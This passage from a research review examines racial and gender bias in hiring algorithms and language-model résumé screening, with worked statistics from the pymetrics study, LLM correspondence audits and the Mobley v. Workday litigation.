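| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.32%) | 82 (10.62%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

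The models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of the positions with enough data, and these positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed.

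The count of 82 positions is conservative. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction that limits their expected share to 5 per cent. Without it, the count is 136 positions, or 17.6 per cent. A position also had to show a statistically significant gap, based on

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ their numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together. Before the correction, the gap counts if z is at least 1.96 in size. Suppose a model recommends 18 of 40 Black applicants and 36 of 60 white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only about 1.5 in size, so the position would not count. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be about 4.7 and it would.

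### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the contrast with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Invented numbers make the arithmetic clear. Each job has 500 Black and 500 white applicants:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
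|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 35% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Both pooled | 52.5% | 55% | 0.95 |

The finance job clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures pass easily. The warehouse results don't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

This cancelling probably explains only part of the pymetrics result, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Positions with small gaps or none can also hide a disparity in other positions by diluting it.

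Pooling can also create a disparity that does not exist at any individual position. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 40 per cent of applicants for one job and 70 per cent for another, regardless of race. If 80 per cent of Black applicants choose the first job and 80 per cent of white applicants choose the second, the pooled rates are 46 and 64 per cent, a ratio of 0.72. Testing each position separately avoids both errors. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this to regulators and note that official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to merge data from different employers.

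The average impact ratio for Black applicants across the 772 positions was 0.839, lower than the pooled 0.90. Some of that difference comes from the method, which compares each group with whichever group did best in that position. In positions with few applicants, one group will often do best by luck. Even white applicants, who had the highest pooled rate, averaged only 0.962 on this measure.

### Where the racial gap could come from

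The study does not trace the disparity to past hiring. Past hiring could have contributed if the chosen employees were mostly of one race and played the games in a way that reflected their schooling or background. The models would then favour similar applicants, even without data on anyone's race. Researchers who knew the race of the employees behind each model could test this by checking whether the gaps were larger where those employees were less diverse.

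The games could also produce gaps between groups if the groups differ in their experience with such tests. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release, and an outside study that it funded confirmed this for seven models. A model that passes such a check can still have adverse impact later if the applicants differ from the people in the test sample.

It is also unclear whether the tool made hiring more or less equal, because the study has no record of how the same employers would have chosen without it. The Stanford HAI summary nevertheless says that these tools "increase racial bias". Bommasani and colleagues mention that Kline and colleagues' experiment found discrimination against Black names in 7 per cent of jobs. That figure is not a baseline for Bommasani and colleagues' 10.62 per cent, because the experiment measured unequal treatment, while the pymetrics data measure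 unequal outcomes.

Data on race were missing for about 60 per cent of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect them. The researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, so they probably undercounted the people and positions affected, as they expect. The percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower among those they couldn't test. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force.

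None of these models was a language model or read résumés. The results therefore support the claim that a tool trained on data about an employer's own staff can produce unequal outcomes without using names or gendered words, but they do not show how a chatbot would rank the same applicants.

### When many employers reject the same people

A shared vendor could affect individuals as well as groups. Someone whom one employer's model scores badly may get bad scores everywhere, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection when it leaves the person without a single recommendation. They compared its frequency with what independent decisions would produce. For a person who applies to k positions with rejection rates r₁ to r_k, independence gives

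P(rejected by all) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

If applicants had an independent 41.8 per cent chance of rejection at each position, about 3 per cent of those who applied to four would be rejected from all four. In fact, 10 per cent were. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten, which is also more than independent rejections would produce, but this group had only 522 people, so 4 per cent is about 21 people.

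Sometimes the cause was a shared model, since 42 models served more than one employer. But few applicants encountered the same model at two companies. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

Independence is a demanding baseline, though. Any consistent judgment of skill, even a perfectly fair one, will reject weak applicants repeatedly, and the researchers had no separate measure of the applicants' skill.

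They defend the baseline with Kline and colleagues' data, in which different employers rejected the same applicant about as often as chance predicts. They grouped fictitious applications that shared features such as first name, race and club memberships, and treated each group as one applicant. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make several employers reject the same real person. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether human recruiters would agree less than the pymetrics models did.

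The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got at least 52 recommendations. Under a more realistic assumption about where people apply, an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

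Hedden and Raghavan doubt that more people end up without jobs when firms use the same hiring algorithm. If the numbers of jobs and candidates stay the same, so does the number of candidates left without a job. When one firm hires its first choice, the next firm using the same ranking hires the runner-up.

They illustrate this with two firms and three candidates. If both firms use one ranking, a given candidate misses out in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own, that candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs. The chance is one in three either way. A fixed pass mark, like the one pymetrics used, doesn't change this unless the employers also create more jobs. Separate algorithms give a person more chances to pass, but somebody else must lose a job for that person to gain one.

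Creel, one of Bommasani's co-authors, has argued that being considered by a human is itself an opportunity people should have. Hedden and Raghavan reply that such consideration is often worth little if no job follows. They also find that employers sharing an algorithm can help or hurt whole groups. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, sharing one would guarantee that the group was shut out. If none did, sharing one would guarantee that no group was shut out, while a mixture of algorithms could still shut one out by accident.

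Their argument refutes the claim that monoculture must leave more people jobless. It is weaker against concerns about who is jobless and for how long. Ten people who each spend a month out of work add up to the same unemployment as one person who spends ten months, but long spells do more damage to health and finances. The pymetrics data cannot show whether shared tools lengthen such spells, because they do not record who eventually found work.

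### A vendor's comparison with language models

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on past hiring can give fairer results than using a general language model. All its authors work at Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software. The study compared Eightfold's Match Score, which learned from hiring records, with nine general models available in 2024 and 2025. It used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs and hid names and other personal details from every model. A candidate counted as selected if the score was at least that model's median.

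| Share selected | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Lowest impact ratio for any racial group | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Only one of the nine general models, DeepSeek R1, kept the ratio for every racial group above 0.8, and only just. GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants most, and its lowest ratio was for Native Americans. It selected Black applicants at 96 per cent of the rate for white applicants, so a low ratio does not mean that a model shared human employers' preference for white applicants over Black ones.

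Match Score also seemed more accurate. The chance that it scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one was 0.85, compared with at most 0.77 for the general models. However, "successful" meant that the employer had interviewed the candidate, made an offer or hired them. Match Score was trained to predict decisions of this kind, while the general models were only prompted to judge how relevant a résumé was to the job. The test therefore rewards agreement with employers, and a model that disagreed with a biased employer would appear less accurate. If recruiters had seen Match Scores when choosing whom to interview, the test would favour Match Score even more.

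The fairness results also pool pairs from many industries and roles. An overall impact ratio of 0.96 is compatible with adverse impact in some jobs, as the pymetrics data showed. The study is still a counterexample to the idea that learning from past hiring must produce large overall disparities. Anzenberg and colleagues credit Match Score's safeguards, but they did not test a version without them.

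### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American court case on hiring algorithms may make more evidence public. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Other plaintiffs have since joined. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Mobley claimed that the tools reflect employers' biases and rely on "biased training data".

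Workday denies the claims. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, it says that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology uses only qualifications, not protected traits. A tool that uses only qualifications could still have a disparate impact if some of them are proxies for protected traits.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which allowed other applicants over 40 to join. The law firm DWT (2025) notes that the legal standard at that stage is low and that courts examine the evidence more closely later. In March 2026 Lin ruled that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants (HR Dive), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*).

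Her ruling of 22 June 2026 decided which claims could continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she kept the claims under California law because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable.

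She also kept one plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that hiring tools can pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. But she dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, both of which the plaintiffs had added without permission. None of these rulings decided whether the software is biased.

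Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs may not see the data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney–client privilege protects the results because Workday's lawyers had selected and used the data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

By September the plaintiffs were seeking class-action status, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In the two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It says that two different companies built the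 three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday also points out that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail everywhere, so similar accounts would be expected whether or not the tools discriminate. Comparing selection rates by race and age at the two groups of employers would be far more informative. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

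## Résumé audits of language models by race, gender and occupation

An employer can ask a general-purpose language model to judge applicants without giving it any past hiring decisions. Researchers can test the model as economists test employers, by submitting applications that differ only in a name. They can query it tens of thousands of times, so an audit can detect very small differences. But audits have produced conflicting findings about which groups the models favour, and the way researchers ask the question affects the answer.

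### Fourteen models and the same applications

The audit by Gao and colleagues most closely follows the experiments on human employers. It uses about 6,000 entry-level US job postings from a mix of firms similar to that in Kline and colleagues' study. For each posting, the researchers wrote four pairs of profiles. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. Each model was given one profile at a time, at temperature zero, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

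This gave 24,024 pairs per model. Only discordant pairs, in which the two profiles get different answers, affect the racial gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, approved only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The callback gap is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, the discordant pairs would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

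χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so luck cannot explain this gap.

The other 13 models came out in 2024 or later, and none clearly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women and two had no clear gap.

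| Model | Release | Profiles approved in the race test | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | not clear | 5.80 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
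| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | not clear | not clear |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap almost equals the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers, but the model approved 91 per cent of candidates, while the employers contacted about a quarter of applicants. The model rejected roughly 10 per cent of the Black-named candidates and 8 per cent of the white-named ones. A recruiter with a few interview slots would have to reject a much larger share of candidates, and the gap could then be larger, smaller or reversed.

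### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced the preference for white applicants in their pretraining text, that post-training then pushed later models to favour minority names, and that better methods have since moved models towards neutrality. The results are consistent with this account but support it only weakly.

The evidence for the first phase comes from a single model. The last phase appears mainly in OpenAI's models: an earlier model favoured white names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear racial gap. Two other companies' 2026 models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1, still favoured Black names, by 1.04 and 1.60 points.

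Gao and colleagues also report that models' racial and gender gaps are correlated, which they take as a sign that one process shifted both. Their published figures give a correlation of about 0.31 across the 13 models with results for both gaps, but about −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. The results for the later models therefore provide no evidence of a shared cause.

Post-training remains a plausible explanation, but the audit covers only finished assistants. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same pairs to a base model and to the assistant built from it, then comparing the probabilities of "yes". If the base model favoured white names and the assistant didn't, post-training would be responsible.

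### A zero gap with many changed answers

A model with no racial gap in approvals may still be reacting to names. GPT-oss-120b assessed pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name. It approved only the white-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named one in 1,421, a gap of just 0.16 percentage points. It approved about 3,100 profiles of each race, or 13 per cent, so more than two in five approvals went to a candidate whose counterpart was rejected.

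Some of these reversals could come from individual names whose effects cancel out within each race. Others may be noise, because commercial servers do not always return the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Submitting each profile twice would distinguish name effects from noise. The results for GPT-oss-120b need particular caution, because its approval rate rose to 45 per cent in the gender test with the same postings and prompt, so something else in the set-up probably changed between the two runs.

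The choice of names is another weakness. Gao and colleagues drew them partly from the lists Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004. Language models' training data presumably includes a great deal about that experiment, so an application from a Lakisha or a Jamal may look more like a discussion of discrimination than like an ordinary application. A model could score these applicants fairly and still mark down applicants with less famous Black names.

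### Applications from real teachers

Other early models did not favor white men as GPT-3.5-turbo did, and GPT-3.5 did not favor them in a second audit. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of video interview answers. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns to match, and replaced the college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random.

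Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, most of them from 2023, summarised each candidate and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. Across the models, female versions of the candidates scored moderately higher than male ones. Black, Hispanic and Asian versions generally scored higher than white ones, though these differences were smaller in Mistral's models.

Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether details of the set-up had produced this pattern. They reworded the prompt, dropped the request for a summary, and told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. They also gave it only the résumé, and replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Women and minority applicants still scored higher.

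These checks rule out several explanations for the conflict with Gao and colleagues, but not all of them. The two teams used different jobs and different names, and Gaebler and colleagues selected their names from North Carolina's voter file. One team asked for a score from 1 to 5, while the other asked for a "yes" or "no". They may also have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, since OpenAI released several under that name. Given the conflicting results, it is too broad to conclude that models from 2023 favour white applicants.

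The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), calls the cause unclear and hypothesises that it lies in post-training meant to correct bias. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a tilt towards women. It scored résumés with ten models and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry. Its term for this, "overdebiasing", also assumes that efforts to correct bias were the cause.

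### Choosing between two candidates

Gaps are larger when a model has to pick one of two candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of about 30,700 decisions, and all 22 favoured women.

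They also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5 per cent of the time. If men and women came first equally often, as the swapping implies, the two preferences can be combined. Let f be the chance that a woman listed first wins, and m the chance that a man listed first wins. Then

(f + m) ÷ 2 = 0.635 and (f + 1 − m) ÷ 2 = 0.569

which gives f ≈ 0.70 and m ≈ 0.57. A man listed first therefore still beat an equally qualified woman more often than not. For any one applicant, position in the prompt mattered more than gender.

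When Rozado then asked the models to score each CV on its own, from 1 to 10, the gender difference nearly vanished. Women scored about 9 per cent of a standard deviation higher overall, and no individual model had a significant gap. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 56.9 per cent of cases in which the models picked the woman when choosing directly.

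The two results are compatible because a forced choice magnifies a slight preference, as it did in Bai and colleagues' tests, while a coarse scale hides it by giving nearly equal CVs the same score. Rozado rightly argues that paired comparisons reveal biases that isolated scoring hides, but this also makes a percentage from a paired test weak evidence of what would happen in a system that scores applicants one at a time.

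In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six mid-sized open models the text of 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal and made them choose which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. The candidates had no résumés, so they differed only in gender and order.

| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, order reversed | Average |
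|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |
| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Granite-3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |

Ministral picked whichever candidate came first, which made it look extremely sexist in the original order. When results are averaged across the two orders, three models favour women, two favour men and one has almost no preference, although the paper's abstract concludes that most models tend to favour men.

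The personality assigned to the model also affected its choices. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that Llama-3.1 chose women for 11 per cent of the jobs when told to be disagreeable, and for more than 95 per cent when told to be highly open to experience.

About 2 per cent of the advertisements specified a gender, and the models usually recommended a candidate of that gender. Llama-3.1 recommended the man for 87 per cent of the advertisements that specified men and the woman for 90 per cent of those that specified women. This discrimination comes from the employer's text, so fairer training data would not prevent it, though training a model to refuse such requests might.

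### Occupations in which each gender loses

An overall rate can look balanced while a model sends men and women to different jobs. To measure this, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the index of dissimilarity:

D = ½ × Σ |share of women's recommendations in occupation o − share of men's recommendations in occupation o|

Suppose 70 per cent of a model's recommendations for women are in care work and 30 per cent in construction, while the figures for men are 40 and 60 per cent. Then D is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30 per cent of the women's recommendations would have to move from care work to construction to match the men's.

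The researchers first adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for half the jobs. D then ranged from 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma. The models recommended women more often for occupations such as personal care, and men more often for occupations such as construction. For Llama-3.1, the words in the job advertisement explained about half the variation in the probability of choosing the woman. That probability was higher when advertisements mentioned empathy, writing or flexible hours, and lower when they mentioned supervision, advanced coding or night shifts.

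Most models also chose women for worse-paid jobs. The gap in advertised pay was about 9 per cent for Llama-3.1 and about 57 per cent for Ministral, but Llama-3 chose women for jobs that paid about 16 per cent more. Ministral tended to pick the first candidate, which hid a strong stereotype in its underlying probabilities. The pay figures cover only the 36 per cent of advertisements that stated a salary.

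The study has no comparable figures for how Indian employers sort real applicants, so it cannot show whether the models exaggerate occupational segregation or merely repeat it.

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, studied occupations using materials closer to real applications. It also separated two stages at which a model could add bias. In the first, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. In the second, models scored applicants and suggested salaries.

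After the researchers removed direct references to gender from the text written in the first stage, a classifier could still identify gender correctly 81 per cent of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier was correct at most 68.2 per cent of the time on real online biographies. The documents and classifiers differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figures raise the possibility that models write more gendered career histories than people do. Bot Mutiny also reports that more specific details of education and experience reduced some of these differences, presumably because the model had less to invent.

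In the screening stage, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), explains that candidates of either gender were at a disadvantage in occupations where their gender was the minority. In the occupations most segregated by gender, the difference in scores was about 2.7 per cent. In occupations less than 10 per cent female, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely than a man to pass the first filter.

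How serious the 4.8-point gap is depends on what share of applicants pass. If half the men passed, women would pass at 90 per cent of the men's rate. If only one in ten men passed, women would pass at about half the men's rate, far below the four-fifths threshold.

Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, describes the study as showing a double loss for women, who first get weaker résumés and then lower ratings. This fits occupations dominated by men but is misleading about screening in general, because the average gender gap was near zero, so women must have gained in other occupations. Gender gaps among human employers cancelled out in the same way in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

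The models' pay advice was less unequal than actual pay, so it did not amplify the inequality. The gap in recommended salaries averaged 1.6 per cent, or about $79 on $5,000 a month, which Carrasco Farré calls far below the real pay gap. However, the real gap also reflects differences in jobs, hours and experience, which the experiment largely held constant.

Telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, which agrees with Gaebler and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5's preferences persisted despite anti-discrimination instructions. But according to SMC España, telling the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent, many times the original gap. An employer who relies on such instructions may therefore get no correction or far too much.

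### A general tilt plus an occupational pattern

Carrasco Farré suggests that opposite gaps in different occupations explain why earlier studies disagreed. They can explain some of the disagreement, but Rozado's models favoured women in all 70 professions, even if the result for carpenters was too small to be statistically clear. Adding a general preference for one gender fits more of the evidence:

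gap in occupation o = a + b × (wₒ − 0.5)

Here a positive gap favours women, and wₒ is women's share of the occupation. The general tilt is a, and b is the strength of the link with the occupation's gender balance. With b set at an invented 10 points, the gaps would be:

| Women in the occupation | No general tilt (a = 0) | Tilt of 5 points towards women (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 points for men | 0.5 for women |
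| 50% | none | 5 for women |
| 95% | 4.5 for women | 9.5 for women |

The middle column resembles the PNAS study. The last column resembles Rozado's results, in which the models chose women more often than men in every profession, and by a wider margin in professions with more women. The correlation between women's share of a profession and how often the models chose women was 0.48. OLMo Instruct's fiction showed a similar pattern.

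An audit of one occupation cannot separate a general tendency to score women higher from a tendency to favor whichever gender is more common in that occupation. Most American schoolteachers are women, so the higher scores for women in Gaebler and colleagues' audit could reflect either. Gao and colleagues' average depends on which entry-level jobs they sampled.

The general tilt also seems much easier to change than the occupational pattern. Changes to instructions, roles and word order greatly shifted the overall share of women, while a plain request for neutrality left the occupational gaps in place. Post-training could have shifted the general tilt (a) and left much of the occupational pattern (b) unchanged. That would fit the evidence from models' internals that post-training preserves stereotyped associations, but nobody has yet measured both quantities in a base model and the assistant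 built from it.

The formula has limits. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that some models favoured women and Black candidates for software engineering jobs, even though the field employs mostly men. They call this "over-alignment". The formula also doesn't cover race, and testing a similar one for race would require data on racial gaps in each occupation.

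### Do the tests predict real screening?

Most audits use a short prompt with less detail than a careful employer would consider sufficient. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported that models with little bias in simple tests became biased when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

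*Minimal But Conditional* (preprint, July 2026) describes a similar attempt to provoke bias in three newer models. The researchers made the candidates weaker, relaxed the prompt and added language about cultural fit. Racial and gender bias remained very small throughout. The models did prefer candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés. The one open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

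The newer models may be less biased, but the two studies tested different companies' models with different prompts, so their results do not establish a trend. A strength of *Minimal But Conditional* is its positive control, which checked that the models responded to real differences in quality. Without that check, a model could appear unbiased because it approves nearly everybody or answers at random.

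Castleman and colleagues made that check their main subject. They collected 186 job descriptions and had two language models write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements of each. Removing some required qualifications produced a worse candidate, and adding some preferred ones produced a better candidate. The right answer was therefore known in advance, with no need to trust the judgment of past recruiters. Their measure of validity is

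criterion validity = pairs in which the model picks the better candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.96, but many models did not exceed 0.95. Larger, newer models generally did better than smaller ones. Models erred more often when the two résumés were similar.

The researchers also made pairs of equally qualified résumés by rewording a résumé and adding different signals of race and gender. A valid model should decline to choose between the two, but the models did not reliably do so. This standard is demanding because a recruiter with one interview slot has to choose somebody. When a model has to choose, Castleman and colleagues instead test whether it selects each group about half the time.

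These results suggest that a name is unlikely to make a model choose a clearly weaker candidate if it picks the better one 96 per cent of the time, but that a name can decide between similarly qualified applicants. Popular jobs attract many of these. When a cut-off falls among hundreds of similar scores, a small shift in scores can change the outcome for dozens of people.

Audits that change only names can miss bias that enters through other parts of an application. Gaebler and colleagues note that a model that deleted names and pronouns before scoring would pass a correspondence audit, yet could still penalise a group through proxies. When they hid names and pronouns from GPT-3.5, differences in selection rates between groups in the real applications hardly changed, and the models could still infer race and gender accurately. Those differences do not prove bias, since the applicants' real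 qualifications may have differed, but a test that changes only names would leave most of them unexamined.

Applicants are also changing their résumés. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had three open models rewrite real résumés to match job postings from before ChatGPT. When candidates in a pool of 20 were ranked by how similar their résumés were to the posting, one rewrite displaced more than half of the top five. A check against the originals flagged 37 to 74 per cent of the rewritten sentences as unsupported. More than a third of the original top five were still displaced after the unsupported content was removed or replaced.

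The study does not report effects by race or gender, and it covers similarity scores, not written verdicts. Combined with the PNAS findings, though, it points to a gap in most audits. Correspondence audits test screeners on matched résumés, but screeners won't receive matched résumés in practice if applicants' writing tools give women and men different career histories. A screener that treats identical applications the same way could then still produce unequal results.

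Existing audits show that names and gender can change a model's judgment under particular prompts. To learn how often this changes real outcomes, researchers would need to run matched applications through the systems employers actually use, with the same instructions and cut-offs, and compare the results with selection rates among real applicants.

### Correction or discrimination?

People who accept these findings can still disagree about whether a tilt towards women or Black applicants is a fault. One argument for the tilt is that it offsets discrimination elsewhere. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest tilt towards Black names in Gao and colleagues' audit, screened applicants before employers saw them. The model would pass about 43.5 per cent of Black-named candidates and 40.5 per cent of white-named ones. If employers then contacted 23.0 per cent of the Black candidates who passed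 and 25.1 per cent of the white ones, as in Kline and colleagues' experiment, about 10.0 per cent of all Black applicants and 10.2 per cent of all white applicants would hear back, which would almost eliminate the original disparity.

A second argument is that if employers have turned down Black applicants more often, a Black applicant may have needed more ability to get the same work history as a white one. Treating the two résumés as equal would then undervalue the Black applicant. Employers could test this claim with data on job performance, but name audits contain no such data.

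Gao and colleagues take the opposing view that a screener should judge each applicant without regard to race or sex. They reject both the preference for white names and the reverse preference. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* also treats the influence of gender and ethnicity as unfair, and suggests masking such information while still monitoring outcomes by group. American law on disparate treatment is consistent with this view. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need not meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

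Treating an accidental tilt as a correction also has a practical problem. In Kline and colleagues' study, a minority of firms did much of the discriminating. The same tilt applied everywhere would therefore do too little at those firms and would create a new disparity at firms that had treated applicants equally.

Models' gender preferences often don't work as a correction, which ought to help women most in the occupations where they face the greatest obstacles. In Rozado's results, models favoured women most in professions that already employed many women, and in the PNAS study women did worse where they were scarce. Some models' preference for women in software engineering does look like a correction, but a model with the more common pattern would favour women for nursing jobs, where men are the minority.

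## Bias that arises in repeated decisions, human review and retraining

Most résumé audits give a model each application separately, so they cannot detect a bias that builds up as the model is given the outcomes of its earlier choices. Bias can also grow or shrink after the model has answered, when people act on its recommendations or developers train the next model on the results.

### A hiring game with four invented groups

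Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, adapted a game that psychologists had used on people. The model plays a consultant who recommends workers to the mayor of Toma City, whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the prompt names a job and lists four new applicants, one from each group, identified only by their group. The model picks one and immediately gets feedback on whether that person was a good fit, which earns a point. The model's weights never change, but the record of earlier rounds stays in the prompt.

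The 20 jobs fall into four categories, according to whether people associate them with warmth, competence, both or neither. Doctors and teachers are in one category, for example, and janitors and cashiers in another. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, though the models were not given this figure. Each model played 30 times under each condition.

The stratification index measures how far each group ends up in its own kind of job:

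SI = average over runs of [log₂ 4 − average over groups of H(g)]

H(g) = −Σ p(j | g) log₂ p(j | g)

Here p(j | g) is the share of group g's hires that fell in job category j. H(g) is 2 if the hires are spread evenly over the four categories and 0 if they are all in one, so the index runs from 0 to 2. With ten hires per group, it takes these values:

| Each group's ten hires across the four categories | Stratification index |
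|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.03 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.15 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 1.08 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 1.53 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

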